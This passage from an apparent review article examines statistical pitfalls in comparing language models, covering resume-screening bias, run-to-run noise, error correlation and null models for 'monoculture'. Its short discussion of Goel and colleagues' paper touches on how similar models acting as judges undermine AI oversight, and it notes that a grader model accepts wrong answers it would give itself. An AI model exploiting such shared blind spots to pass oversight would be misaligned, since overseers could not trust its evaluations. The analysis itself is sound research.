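| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 74% | 18% | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 92% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 72% | 96% | 43% |

Easy pairs made the models look more alike, which is another case of dilution. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3 12B were 12 points apart when the candidates differed by one qualification, but 1 or 2 points apart when the candidates differed by three.

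Models with similar accuracy also failed in different ways. The two Llama models chose the better software engineer 74% and 72% of the time. When they didn't, the smaller model usually chose the worse candidate, while the larger one nearly always abstained. The smaller model picked a winner between equally qualified candidates 82% of the time, compared with 4% for the larger one. An employer using the smaller model would get many arbitrary rejections, while one using the larger model would have to review many pairs by hand.

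More than half of the nine models made the same error in about 13% of cases where the candidates differed in education, and about 12% where they differed in soft skills such as curiosity. Most errors were abstentions, and some candidate pairs were nearly identical, so even unrelated models would probably share some of these errors.

When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, GPT-5 selected each race and gender at nearly the same rate. Claude Sonnet 4 did not, even though it was the most accurate model overall.

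### Rewording and repeated calls

Applicants in a varied pool differ in how they write and in what they can do. To isolate the effect of writing, Chen and Xiao rewrote each bullet-point resume in four ways: with redundant summaries, as paragraphs, in polished AI prose, and with the layout errors that software makes when extracting text from a document. Automatic checks then removed 5 of the 510 resumes because the rewriting might have changed the facts. The models scored each resume separately, and the candidate with the higher score won each two-way comparison.

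| Model | Stronger candidate scored higher | Comparisons that changed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |

Again, similar accuracy can conceal different behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B were almost equally accurate, but rewriting changed a third more of Qwen's comparisons.

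These rates overstate how often the models reversed a clear preference, because a change from a tie to a win counts as much as a full reversal. Each occupation had six candidates, two at each of three levels of competence. The two at each level were designed to be equal, so 3 of the 15 possible pairs had no better candidate. But both candidates in a pair always switched to the same style. Real applicants use different styles, which might change more decisions.

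Some of the changes may be noise, because Chen and Xiao report no repeated calls on unchanged text. Gao and colleagues' split decisions may also be noise. GPT-oss-120b favoured the white-sounding name in 1,382 pairs and the Black-sounding name in 1,421. This near-even balance could mean that particular names sway the model in both directions, or that its answers to borderline cases vary from call to call.

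A model's scores can vary between runs even when the temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. Gao and colleagues' assumption that this setting removed all noise is therefore unsafe. Tan and colleagues repeated a scoring run up to ten times at temperature zero. Gemini-2.5-Flash gave identical scores every time, but the average scores of Grok-4-Fast, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted slightly.

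Roy and colleagues made 20 calls per resume, which is enough to separate the noise from the interaction. They don't report this split, but their estimates of how much each qualification affected each model's scores show the interaction clearly. Removing evidence of database skills from the backend engineer's resume lowered the score by 19.6 points with GPT-OSS, 7.7 with MiniMax and 3.9 with both DeepSeek and Nemotron. Removing evidence of workflow coordination from a hospital operations manager's resume lowered it by only 1.3 points with GPT-OSS but 7.8 with Nemotron. Compared with Nemotron, GPT-OSS therefore penalized missing database skills more and missing workflow coordination less.

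### Conflicting results on group bias

The US studies mostly agree on the direction of racial gaps. In models released since 2024, every racial gap that Gao and colleagues found favoured Black-sounding names. Castleman and colleagues found that models forced to choose between equal candidates selected white men least often. Roy and colleagues tested names associated with US racial and ethnic groups and found 29 significant differences for Nemotron and none for the other three models, so a pooled result would have misdescribed all four.

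In Singapore, Tan and colleagues found that resumes suggesting Chinese or Caucasian men generally did best, while those suggesting Malay or Indian women tended to do worst. The 18 models ranked the eight groups in fairly similar orders. Agreement was 0.73 in direct comparison and 0.48 in score-and-shortlist, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical orders). The rankings also varied by job. In direct comparison, 15 of the 18 models ranked Chinese men first for jobs with a balanced workforce, but only 4 did for jobs held mostly by women.

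Both these results and the conflicting US results could be right, because names signal a group and little else, whereas a robotics club or a second language might suggest a useful skill. To check this, Tan and colleagues ran four models on resumes that differed only in the languages listed, for jobs with no language requirement. The Chinese-associated version won most often with all four models, but the gap between the best and worst languages ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5-mini. A language could still seem useful to an employer in Singapore, so the test does not settle whether the preference is about ethnicity.

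### Whether varying the resumes makes models converge

None of the six teams repeated the 2025 comparison by testing the same models on many copies of one resume and then on many different resumes. Chen and Xiao came closest by varying the text while keeping each candidate's competence fixed. But they measured how much each model's decisions changed and did not report whether the gap between the models' average scores grew or shrank.

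Castleman and colleagues tested models on both generated and real resumes, which provides an indirect test of whether varied inputs hide differences between models. The gap between the most and least accurate models grew from 25 points on generated software resumes to 49 points on real resumes, which vary more in style. Most of that increase came from Llama 3.3 70B alone. Gemma 3 12B was 7 points more accurate than Gemini 2.0 Flash on the generated resumes but 9 points less accurate on the real ones.

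Roy and colleagues' scores could show how much of the gap between models on a single resume remains when scores are averaged over all the resumes. For each of the 210 resumes, an analyst could average each model's 20 calls and find the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models. The analyst could then compare the average of these gaps with the gap between the models' averages over all the resumes. The overall gap can't exceed the average single-resume gap, and it will be smaller if the highest- or lowest-scoring model changes from one resume to the next, because opposite differences partly cancel. The 15 versions of each baseline resume are so similar that the result would rest on about 14 independent resumes.

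## Why varied inputs raise measured agreement between models

Two models with equal average scores can still differ on particular inputs, so evaluators often also compare them input by input. They usually report a correlation or, for right-or-wrong answers, the share of questions on which the models agree. Both figures tend to rise when the inputs are more varied, even if the models disagree about each input as much as before.

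### Correlation depends on the spread of the inputs

Suppose two models score the same resumes. Each score consists of a shared signal, with variance $S$ across the resumes, and a model-specific part, with variance $D$. In the earlier breakdown, the shared signal is the input effect, and the model-specific part is the model-by-input interaction plus call-to-call noise.

Each model's scores then have variance $S + D$, and because the private parts are unrelated, the covariance between the two models' scores is $S$. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which also determines how much a paired comparison helps:

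$$r = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S+D}\,\sqrt{S+D}} = \frac{S}{S+D}$$

In the invented example below, the private part always has a standard deviation of 8 points, so $D$ is 64. In a pool of similar candidates, the shared signal has a standard deviation of 4 points, so $S$ is 16 and $r$ is 16/80, or 0.2. In a pool that ranges from hopeless to excellent, the shared signal has a standard deviation of 16 points, so $S$ is 256 and $r$ is 256/320, or 0.8.

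| | Similar candidates | Varied candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the models | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation of the difference between their scores | 11.3 points | 11.3 points |
| Overlap if each model shortlists its top half | 56% | 80% |

The difference between the two models' scores for a resume depends only on the part of each score that the models don't share. The standard deviation of this difference is $\sqrt{2 \times 64}$, or 11.3 points, in either pool.

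The correlation of 0.80 correctly describes the varied pool, where the models produce more similar shortlists (the shortlist overlaps assume normally distributed scores), but it may not hold for another pool. An employer might test two models on everyone who applied, find a correlation of 0.80, and then use one model to choose among candidates who have already passed a first screening. Those candidates are more alike, so the choice of model would matter much more than the test suggested.

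### What limits of agreement show instead

The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman gave medical researchers this warning in 1986. Researchers often cited a high correlation as evidence that a new instrument could replace an old one, although a wide range of patients could produce a high correlation by itself. Bland and Altman recommended looking at the differences between the two instruments' readings, and summarising them as limits of agreement:

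$$\text{average difference} \pm 1.96 \times \text{standard deviation of the differences}$$

If the differences are roughly normal, about 95% of them fall between these limits. For the two models above, the limits are −22 and +22 points in both pools. If model 1 also scored candidates 5 points higher on average, the limits would be −17 and +27, but the correlation would not change, because adding a constant to one model's scores does not affect it. An employer can compare the limits of agreement directly with the shortlist cutoff. If the cutoff is 65, a candidate who gets 75 from one model could easily fall below it with the other.

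A single pair of limits can still mislead if the models differ more over strong candidates than over weak ones, because the limits will be too narrow for the strong candidates and too wide for the weak ones. Plotting each difference against the average of the two scores would show this pattern. Limits of agreement also combine lasting disagreement with noise. If noise made up 9 of the 64 units of private variance, averaging over many calls would narrow the limits only from ±22 to ±21 points.

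### Seven models reading the same transcripts

Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models rate transcripts of company calls and found an average rank correlation of 0.52 between models. The correlation ranged from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for the specificity ratio, the proportion of a text made up of specific items such as names, dates and sums of money. The table covers six of their 13 measures. Its fifth column shows the result of the formula above, with the transcript share as $S$ and the remainder as $D$.

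| Measure | Variance from transcripts | Variance from models | Remainder | $S/(S+D)$ | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74% | 10% | 16% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Innovation | 52% | 25% | 23% | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Uncertainty | 21% | 62% | 17% | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Management clarity | 26% | 29% | 45% | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Integrity | 13% | 59% | 28% | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Specificity ratio | 4% | 68% | 28% | 0.12 | 0.23 |

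The last two columns put the measures in the same order. Their values need not match exactly, because one column uses ranks and the formula assumes that every model's scores have the same spread.

Models' scores can correlate well even when they differ widely, as they did for uncertainty. Its correlation of 0.64 was the third highest of the 13, but most of the variance came from some models being more lenient overall than others. For a typical call, the seven models' uncertainty scores had a standard deviation 0.91 times that of all the uncertainty scores together. A researcher who switched models would keep much of the ranking but get very different scores.

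The transcripts may simply vary more in sentiment than in integrity, since large companies have good and bad quarters but probably talk about ethics in similar ways. The published figures cannot show whether this is true, because they are shares of a different total for each measure. A high transcript share could mean that the transcripts differ a lot or that the parts specific to each model are small. The scales also differ, since sentiment runs from −1 to +1 and the other measures run from 0 to 1.

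However, Boustanifar and Mansouri found that the models' low agreement on the specificity ratio came partly from errors in counting words, which have nothing to do with range. The models had to count the specific items and divide by the number of words, but their word counts ran from about a tenth of the true count to more than twice it. Substituting the true count raised the average correlation from 0.23 to 0.47. On a random sample of 250 calls, replacing an OpenAI model and a Google model with their 2026 successors also raised the correlation between the two, from 0.37 to 0.61. The texts did not change in either comparison, so the scores must have contained less variation specific to each model.

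The range of scores may also affect how confidence appears to relate to agreement. Each model reported how sure it was of every score. When the researchers kept only the calls on which both models in a pair were relatively confident, the average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48, and stricter cutoffs lowered it as far as 0.33. For climate risk and political risk, the models were most confident about calls that they scored zero, so keeping only confident scores removed nearly all the variation that a correlation needs. The drop therefore may not mean that confident models disagree more. A better test is whether more confident scores are closer to the average of all seven models. They were barely closer (the correlation between confidence and distance from the average was −0.08), so confidence seems to have little relation to agreement.

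### Right-or-wrong answers and chance agreement

Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If model 1 answers a proportion $p_1$ of the questions correctly and model 2 a proportion $p_2$, two unrelated models would agree on

$$p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

of the questions. The first term covers questions that both get right and the second covers questions that both get wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions by chance.

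This formula is a null model, which describes how often models would agree if they were independent. It assumes that a model is equally likely to answer every question correctly, which is rarely true. Suppose two models each have a 95% chance of answering each question in one half of a test correctly, and a 25% chance for each question in the other half. Each is 60% accurate overall, so the formula predicts that they will agree on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%, of the questions.

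Now suppose that, once the difficulty of a question is known, knowing one model's result doesn't help predict the other's. The models agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of the easy questions and on $0.25^2 + 0.75^2$, or 62.5%, of the hard ones, for an average of 76.5%. An evaluator who knew only the models' accuracies would see 24.5 points more agreement than those accuracies explain, and might conclude that the models had learned to make the same mistakes.

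Question difficulty plays the same role here as the shared signal in the resume scores. The chance of a correct answer has a standard deviation of 0.35 across the questions, so $S$ is 0.1225. A right-or-wrong result with 60% accuracy has a total variance of 0.24. The correlation between the models is therefore 0.1225/0.24, or 0.51. If every question had a 60% chance of a correct answer, the correlation would be zero and the models would agree on 52% of the questions.

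### Two studies that found models too alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on an existing measure that uses this chance formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

An error consistency of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies, and 1 means that they always agree. "Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" introduces a version called CAPA, which also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. The paper sorts 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compares each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

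Goel and colleagues worry about this because developers increasingly use one model to judge or train another. But in the example above, the simpler right-or-wrong measure gives a $\kappa$ of 0.51 for two models whose only connection is that they answer the same questions.

Differences in question difficulty could even create the trend. Weak models that mostly guess might answer 30% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones correctly. Because these rates are so close, $\kappa$ would be only 0.01. As models improved, they would master the easy questions first, and $\kappa$ would rise towards 0.51 even though the models remained independent.

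Goel and colleagues considered this objection. They found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. That is somewhat reassuring, but the extra agreement in the example comes from mixing easy and hard questions, and it appears even if the models agree no more than chance predicts within each kind. Comparing similarity on easy and hard questions would rule out this effect only if chance agreement were calculated separately for each kind, using each model's accuracy on those questions.

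Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided part of this problem by measuring how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On a question with four options, models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time, however hard the question was.

| | HELM (Stanford) | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
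| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, average pair of models | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

Random choice among the wrong options is also a null model, and a doubtful one, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose each question has three wrong options. On half the questions, one wrong option attracts 80% of the errors and the other two attract 10% each, while on the rest the errors spread evenly. Two unrelated models that are both wrong would then choose the same wrong option about 66% of the time on the first half and 33% on the second, or about 50% overall. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers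 are closer to the right one and some questions are harder than others.

Tempting wrong answers cannot easily explain all of the agreement between models. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of the test. If the questions alone were responsible, other pairs of similar accuracy should have matched almost as often. The two models are probably connected, although Kim and colleagues knew of no connection that either company had disclosed.

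Castleman and colleagues used a similar measure in their resume experiment and got a different result. When models could abstain, their errors matched less often than the one-third rate the study treated as chance. When they had to choose a candidate, the three best models matched more than 75% of the time, compared with a stated chance rate of one half. These baselines look wrong for pairs in which one candidate is better. If models can abstain, there are two possible errors, so random errors would match half the time. If they must choose, there is only one possible error, so errors would always match. Unless the study defined its rate differently, the first result still shows unusually varied errors, but the second is hard to interpret.

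### The resume ratings

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. They supplied human ratings for 450 of the 1,800 pairs and subtracted these from the models' ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the resulting differences had a correlation of about 0.65. This suggests that the models misjudge candidates in the same way.

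The human ratings complicate this conclusion. If a human rater is unusually harsh towards one resume, subtracting that rating makes every model look too generous towards it. When the human's private part has variance $H$, even two models with unrelated private parts will have residuals with a correlation of

$$\frac{H}{H + D}$$

If the human is as idiosyncratic as each model, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.50. It also predicts a higher correlation for models that stay closer to the shared signal, because their $D$ is smaller. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found more correlated residuals among models that matched the human ratings better. The models may well share mistakes too, but a single set of human ratings isn't enough to separate those from the human's own mistakes. Several independent human ratings of each combination would help.

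The choice of resumes probably raised the models' raw agreement as well. The resumes and jobs came from three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting or finance), with 20 resumes and 10 jobs in each. Two-thirds of the combinations therefore paired a resume with a job from another field, and the models' average ratings were lower for these. Two models that agree a consultant is a poor fit for a web development job may still choose different web developers for it.

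The same issue affects a simulation based on these ratings, in which Kim and colleagues had 20 firms with the same job description each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected model, about 20% got none. The researchers note that some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. Twenty careful human recruiters would presumably also reject many of the same people.

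### Allowing for the difficulty of each question

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much such findings depend on the null model. They use "monoculture" to mean that models agree more than independent models would. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and Kim and colleagues' study.

Their null model comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It uses one table of right and wrong answers to estimate both the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. In the version used here, the probability that model $j$ gets item $i$ right is

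$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is higher for easier items, and $a_i$ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\Phi$ turns the sum into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%. For a model with ability 0, a $d$ of 1.64 gives the 95% in the earlier example and a $d$ of −0.67 gives the 25%. If $a$ is 1, a model with ability 1 would answer those questions correctly 99.6% and 63% of the time.

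After estimating these numbers, Jo and colleagues calculated each model's predicted probability of answering each item correctly and subtracted it from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They then correlated these residuals between models. If two models both fail an item that the null model gives them a low probability of passing, the residuals are small. If they both fail an item that it gives them a high probability of passing, both residuals are large and negative, which counts as evidence that the models are alike. In the earlier example, this method would find no excess correlation if it estimated the difficulties correctly.

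The analysis used larger versions of the two datasets from Kim and colleagues, with 72 models on 14,042 HELM questions and 451 models on 11,994 Hugging Face questions. Each answer option counted as a separate item, so the null model could also account for tempting wrong answers. Treating each question as one item gave similar results.

The researchers compared four null models: Kim and colleagues' baseline, Goel and colleagues' baseline, an item response model that gave every item the same difficulty, and the full model, which let difficulty vary by item. Under the first three, most models showed strong excess correlation with each other. Under the full model, the excess correlation shrank substantially in both datasets, and for some pairs it fell from strongly positive to slightly negative. Slightly negative values don't show that models tend to make different mistakes. When the null model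 matches the proportion of models that got an item right, the residuals for that item roughly cancel out, so positive residuals for some models require negative ones for others.

### Widening the pool of models

The method estimates an item's difficulty from the same models whose similarity it is supposed to test, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look difficult. The result therefore doesn't establish that earlier researchers mistook difficulty for monoculture.

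If a pool contains only ten near-identical models that all pass the same 60% of questions and fail the rest, the questions they pass look trivially easy and the others look impossible. The null model then predicts every result, so the residuals are zero and no monoculture appears. If the pool also includes ten unrelated models that each answer any question correctly 60% of the time, then on average 80% of the pool passes the questions that the near-copies pass, and 30% passes the ones they fail. If the null model predicts these rates, each near-copy has a residual of about +0.2 on the first kind of question and −0.3 on the second. The near-copies now look almost perfectly correlated, although their answers have not changed.

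Jo and colleagues found this effect in real data. They kept the same null model, which accounts for difficulty, and changed which AI models were in the pool. When the pool contained only OpenAI's models from HELM, the excess correlation between them looked like noise. As the researchers added other companies' models, the OpenAI models began to look alike.

The researchers repeated the experiment with simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees and should behave alike because they share a method. By themselves, the forests seemed uncorrelated, but they began to look similar after the researchers added 2 logistic regressions and 15 small neural networks. The estimated difficulties of the items also spread out more evenly, whereas many items had seemed either very easy or very hard when the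 pool contained only forests.

The last step of this experiment is an illustration more than a finding. The researchers added 25 artificial models whose chance of success did not depend on the item. These models pull the estimated difficulties closer together, which leaves more of the forests' agreement unexplained. Anyone could make real models look more alike by adding enough artificial ones, so the pool has to consist of models relevant to the question.

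### A null model that explains everything

A more detailed null model can account for more agreement. Jo and colleagues prove that, whatever pattern of agreement a set of models shows, some null model in which the models are independent reproduces it exactly.

In the proof, each question has a hidden type that lists which models answer it correctly. With three models there are eight types, such as "models 1 and 2 pass, model 3 fails". Given the type, every model's result is certain, so one model's result adds no information about another's, and the models are independent. Each type occurs as often as its pattern of results does in the data. With 72 models there could be $2^{72}$ types, far more than the number of questions.

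Nobody would seriously propose that null model, but less extreme ones also reduce the excess correlation. A two-dimensional item response model describes each AI model by two abilities, perhaps in mathematics and reading, and weights them differently for each question. The researchers fitted item response models with up to 64 dimensions, and the excess correlation shrank towards zero in both datasets. At some point the extra dimensions may describe not skills but which AI models share a developer or training data, which is the similarity the analysis was meant to detect. No statistical test can identify that point unless someone first decides which similarities to treat as normal.

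### Why variety also helps

Varied inputs inflate measured agreement between models when the null model ignores difficulty, but they also make it possible to estimate difficulty and ability. All models pass if every question is easy, so their abilities remain unknown. When all models behave alike, nobody can tell whether they share habits or the questions are very easy or very hard.

Jo and colleagues express this as a bound. Let $h$ measure how much the questions and models vary in the direction in which they vary least. Two sets of estimates might produce almost the same predictions, differing by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. Apart from harmless changes of scale, the distance between those estimates is then at most proportional to

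$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{h}}$$

Quadrupling $h$ halves the bound. When $h$ is close to zero, very different difficulties and abilities can fit the same answers equally well but imply different amounts of excess correlation. The result applies only near the best-fitting estimates and concerns their precision, so a varied dataset can still give precise estimates for a null model that is wrong.

### Two readings of the same benchmarks

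To look for further structure, Jo and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional model to each dataset. On HELM, the models' two abilities fell along a single line that closely followed overall accuracy, so one ability seems enough to describe them. The models may be independent once their ability and the questions' difficulty are accounted for, or they may be so alike that their shared weaknesses make some questions look difficult. The researchers do not choose between these explanations, and the data do not favor either.

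They describe the HELM dataset as including open-weight models, and Kim and colleagues' list of HELM models includes versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Their suggestion that HELM may lack variety because it contains only closed-source models therefore cannot be right. The open-weight models might still resemble the closed ones if their developers used similar data and methods.

On the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that did not follow overall accuracy. Differences in skill between subjects did not explain the clusters, but the models' families and contributors largely did. The researchers conclude that these models share some behaviour beyond what difficulty explains. This is the firmer of the two results, but it may not apply to models that companies build separately, because many models on that leaderboard are adaptations of a few originals. Among the leaderboard's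 500 most accurate models, Kim and colleagues found 451 with usable data. They kept 349, partly by taking no more than five from any individual who had adapted other developers' work. The newer study's 451 models are presumably the full set from before that reduction.

For some decisions, only the raw rate of shared errors matters, whichever explanation is right. A candidate rejected by every employer's model gets no interview, whether the models share a blind spot or the resume is weak. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it tended to overrate the less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

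How to reduce those errors depends on their cause. If two models fail together because the questions are hard, replacing one with an equally capable model from another company will help little. If they fail together because of similar training, a model with different training might catch errors that both miss.

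## Differences found beneath equal average scores

Two models that each answer 70% of a test correctly may miss the same questions or largely different ones. Some researchers have looked for such differences by comparing models' stored answers question by question, while others have designed new inputs to reveal them. Both methods find many differences, but the counts can be misleading. The same model can answer a question differently from one call to the next, so some differences between stored answers may be noise. Inputs chosen because models disagree on them make disagreement look more common than it is.

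### Equal accuracy, different answers

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' stored answers to two tests of knowledge and reasoning. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines, and GPQA has 448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For each pair of models, Yang and Wang counted the questions that the two answered differently.

Models with comparable accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 65% of GPQA questions. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the ranges were 16% to 38% on MMLU-Pro and 17% to 32% on GPQA.

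The highest figures may largely reflect guessing. Suppose two models know the same 30% of the answers and guess at random among ten options on the rest. Each would be 37% accurate, but they would give different answers to 63% of the questions.

Guessing explains less of the disagreement between strong models, but differences in accuracy explain some of it. A model with 62% accuracy and one with 78% must disagree on at least 16% of the questions, and the range of disagreement for strong models seems to include every pair above 60% accuracy, not just closely matched ones. Strong models also disagree less than chance would predict. By chance, two models that are each 70% accurate would disagree on at least 42% of the questions. Still, replacing one of these strong models with another would change the answer to at least one question in six.

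### How much disagreement noise would produce

Yang and Wang conclude that this variation is not random noise, because the models received fixed prompts and used deterministic decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. Checking this would require knowing how often two runs of the same model disagree.

Suppose a model always gets the same 60% of questions right and the same 20% wrong, and has an even chance on each of the rest. Its average accuracy is 70%. Two runs will, on average, get different results on half of the uncertain questions, or 10% of the test. In general, if the model answers a question correctly with probability $q$, two runs get different results on it with probability $2q(1-q)$.

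Wang's measurements suggest that this much noise is common when models generate words partly at random. For two models with accuracy near $p$, the variance of the difference between their right-or-wrong scores is usually close to $p(1-p)$. If the accuracies are equal, this variance is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, or about 21% at 70% accuracy. Since noise usually makes up more than half of that, two runs of the same model would get different results on more than 10% of the questions. On MATH500, noise typically made up more than four-fifths, which implies about 17%.

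Deterministic decoding should eliminate this noise, but often doesn't. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks at temperature zero. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of questions about following directions, but only 50% of college mathematics questions.

These figures give a minimum for the disagreement between two runs. If one run out of ten differs from the others, 9 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, or 20%. Two runs of GPT-4o therefore disagreed on at least 10% of the college mathematics questions on average. For Llama-3-70B, which was consistent on only 25% of those questions, the minimum is 15%. For GPT-4o on public relations questions, it is 1.5%. The noise may come from online services processing many users' requests together, because Atil and colleagues got identical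 results when they ran a small Llama model on their own hardware without the usual optimisations.

On MMLU-Pro, the disagreement rate is 16% between the most similar strong models and 38% between the least similar. Noise of 10% to 15% would account for most of the first figure but less than half of the second. Yang and Wang are therefore probably right that equally accurate models make different mistakes, but their rates overstate how many of these differences would appear again if the models were retested. Running the models repeatedly on the same questions would show how large the overstatement is.

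### Swapping the model in published research

Disagreement matters to researchers who use models to label data, because their conclusions may depend on which items a model gets wrong. Yang and Wang illustrate this with a simulated study of 10,000 patients, in which an antibiotic raises the chance of a side effect. The true effect size is 1.0 on the statistical model's scale.

One simulated labeller makes errors at random on 15% of the patient records, which shrinks the estimated effect to 0.62. Another is 93.6% accurate but misses a quarter of the side effects among patients who took the new drug and hardly any among the others. Its labels give an estimate of 0.37, which makes the drug look much safer than it is. A third is about as accurate, at 93.8%, but misses side effects mostly among patients who did not take the drug. Its labels give an estimate of 1.43, which makes the drug look more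 dangerous than it is.

Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight language models. One was a trial of reading lessons for 5,494 American schoolchildren, in which trained raters had marked the children's essays. The original effect on essays about social studies was 0.44. With the models' marks, it ranged from 0.19 for Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 for Gemma-3-27B, which is more than 80% higher. The benefit was still statistically significant with each model's marks.

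If a model marks less consistently, its marks may show a smaller effect even if it treats both groups of children fairly, because an effect size usually compares the gap between groups with the spread of the scores. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-oss-120B's marks had the highest correlation with the human marks (0.73) and gave a modest effect, while Gemma's had a correlation of 0.65 and gave the largest effect.

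The other study examined whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. The original labels from crowdsourced workers gave a difference of about 0.24 in the predicted probability that a report would mention officials. GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B also gave a positive difference, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave a negative one. Gemma and GPT-oss-120B disagreed on half of the news items.

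Noise is a less likely explanation here, because Yang and Wang ran the models themselves with settings designed to make the results reproducible. But the eight models ranged from about 7 billion to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the re-analyses did not match them by benchmark accuracy. The re-analyses therefore show that the choice of model can change a published result, but not that this would happen with models that score equally on MMLU-Pro. Some of the disagreement over news items may also come from some models being more lenient overall.

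### Answers that change while accuracy stays still

A model can also start missing different questions while its average stays the same. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed long strings of nonsense words before questions from four tests. Eight models answered each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using each of ten strings twice.

With the extra text, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy on 500 MMLU-Pro questions rose by 0.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 20.6 points on the tenth of questions where the text hurt it most, but gains on other questions made up for the loss.

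The 20.6-point drop is too high because the same calls were used both to choose the worst questions and to measure the drop. A question was more likely to be among the worst if, by chance, the model did unusually well without the extra text or unusually badly with it. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang corrected for this by splitting the calls into two random halves. They used one half to choose the worst tenth of questions and the other to measure the drop, then swapped the halves and averaged the results over 200 such splits. This reduced GPT-5.5's drop to 12.0 points.

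| Model | Change in average accuracy (points) | Drop on worst tenth, same calls | Drop on worst tenth, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 20.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 30.7 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 29.9 | 20.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 35.2 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 36.8 | 29.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 56.5 | 51.8 |

The corrected figures may be slightly low, because using only half the calls to identify the worst questions is less reliable than using all of them. Meaningless text clearly changed some answers a great deal.

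The extra text changed the model-by-input interaction, affecting different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in accuracy on each question had an average correlation of 0.00 between pairs of models. Noise is unlikely to explain this, because the changes measured from two halves of a single model's calls had an average correlation of 0.73.

If a few meaningless words can change which questions a model gets right, some disagreements between models may depend on the exact prompt. This weakens Yang and Wang's conclusion that disagreement under fixed prompts comes from systematic differences in how models represent and reason about information. Reasoning before answering makes models steadier. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its average change per question on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points, after subtracting the estimated noise.

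### A trend that reverses in subsets

An average can also hide a reversal across hundreds of models. Researchers often test image classifiers on both familiar data, from the same sources as the training data, and unfamiliar data, such as X-rays from a different hospital. Models that do better on one usually do better on the other. Many researchers have inferred from this that models seldom rely on shortcuts that would help on familiar data but hurt on unfamiliar data, such as recognising an animal by the daylight in the photograph.

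Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for unfamiliar examples on which this pattern fails. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each dataset and recorded which unfamiliar examples each model got right. Their program, OODSelect, then searched for a subset of a given size on which the models that were most accurate on familiar examples tended to do worst. It gave every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights step by step to lower the correlation between accuracy on familiar examples and accuracy on the subset.

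The table shows the largest subset they found in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3, their threshold for a real reversal.

| Task | Models | Unfamiliar examples | Largest subset with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
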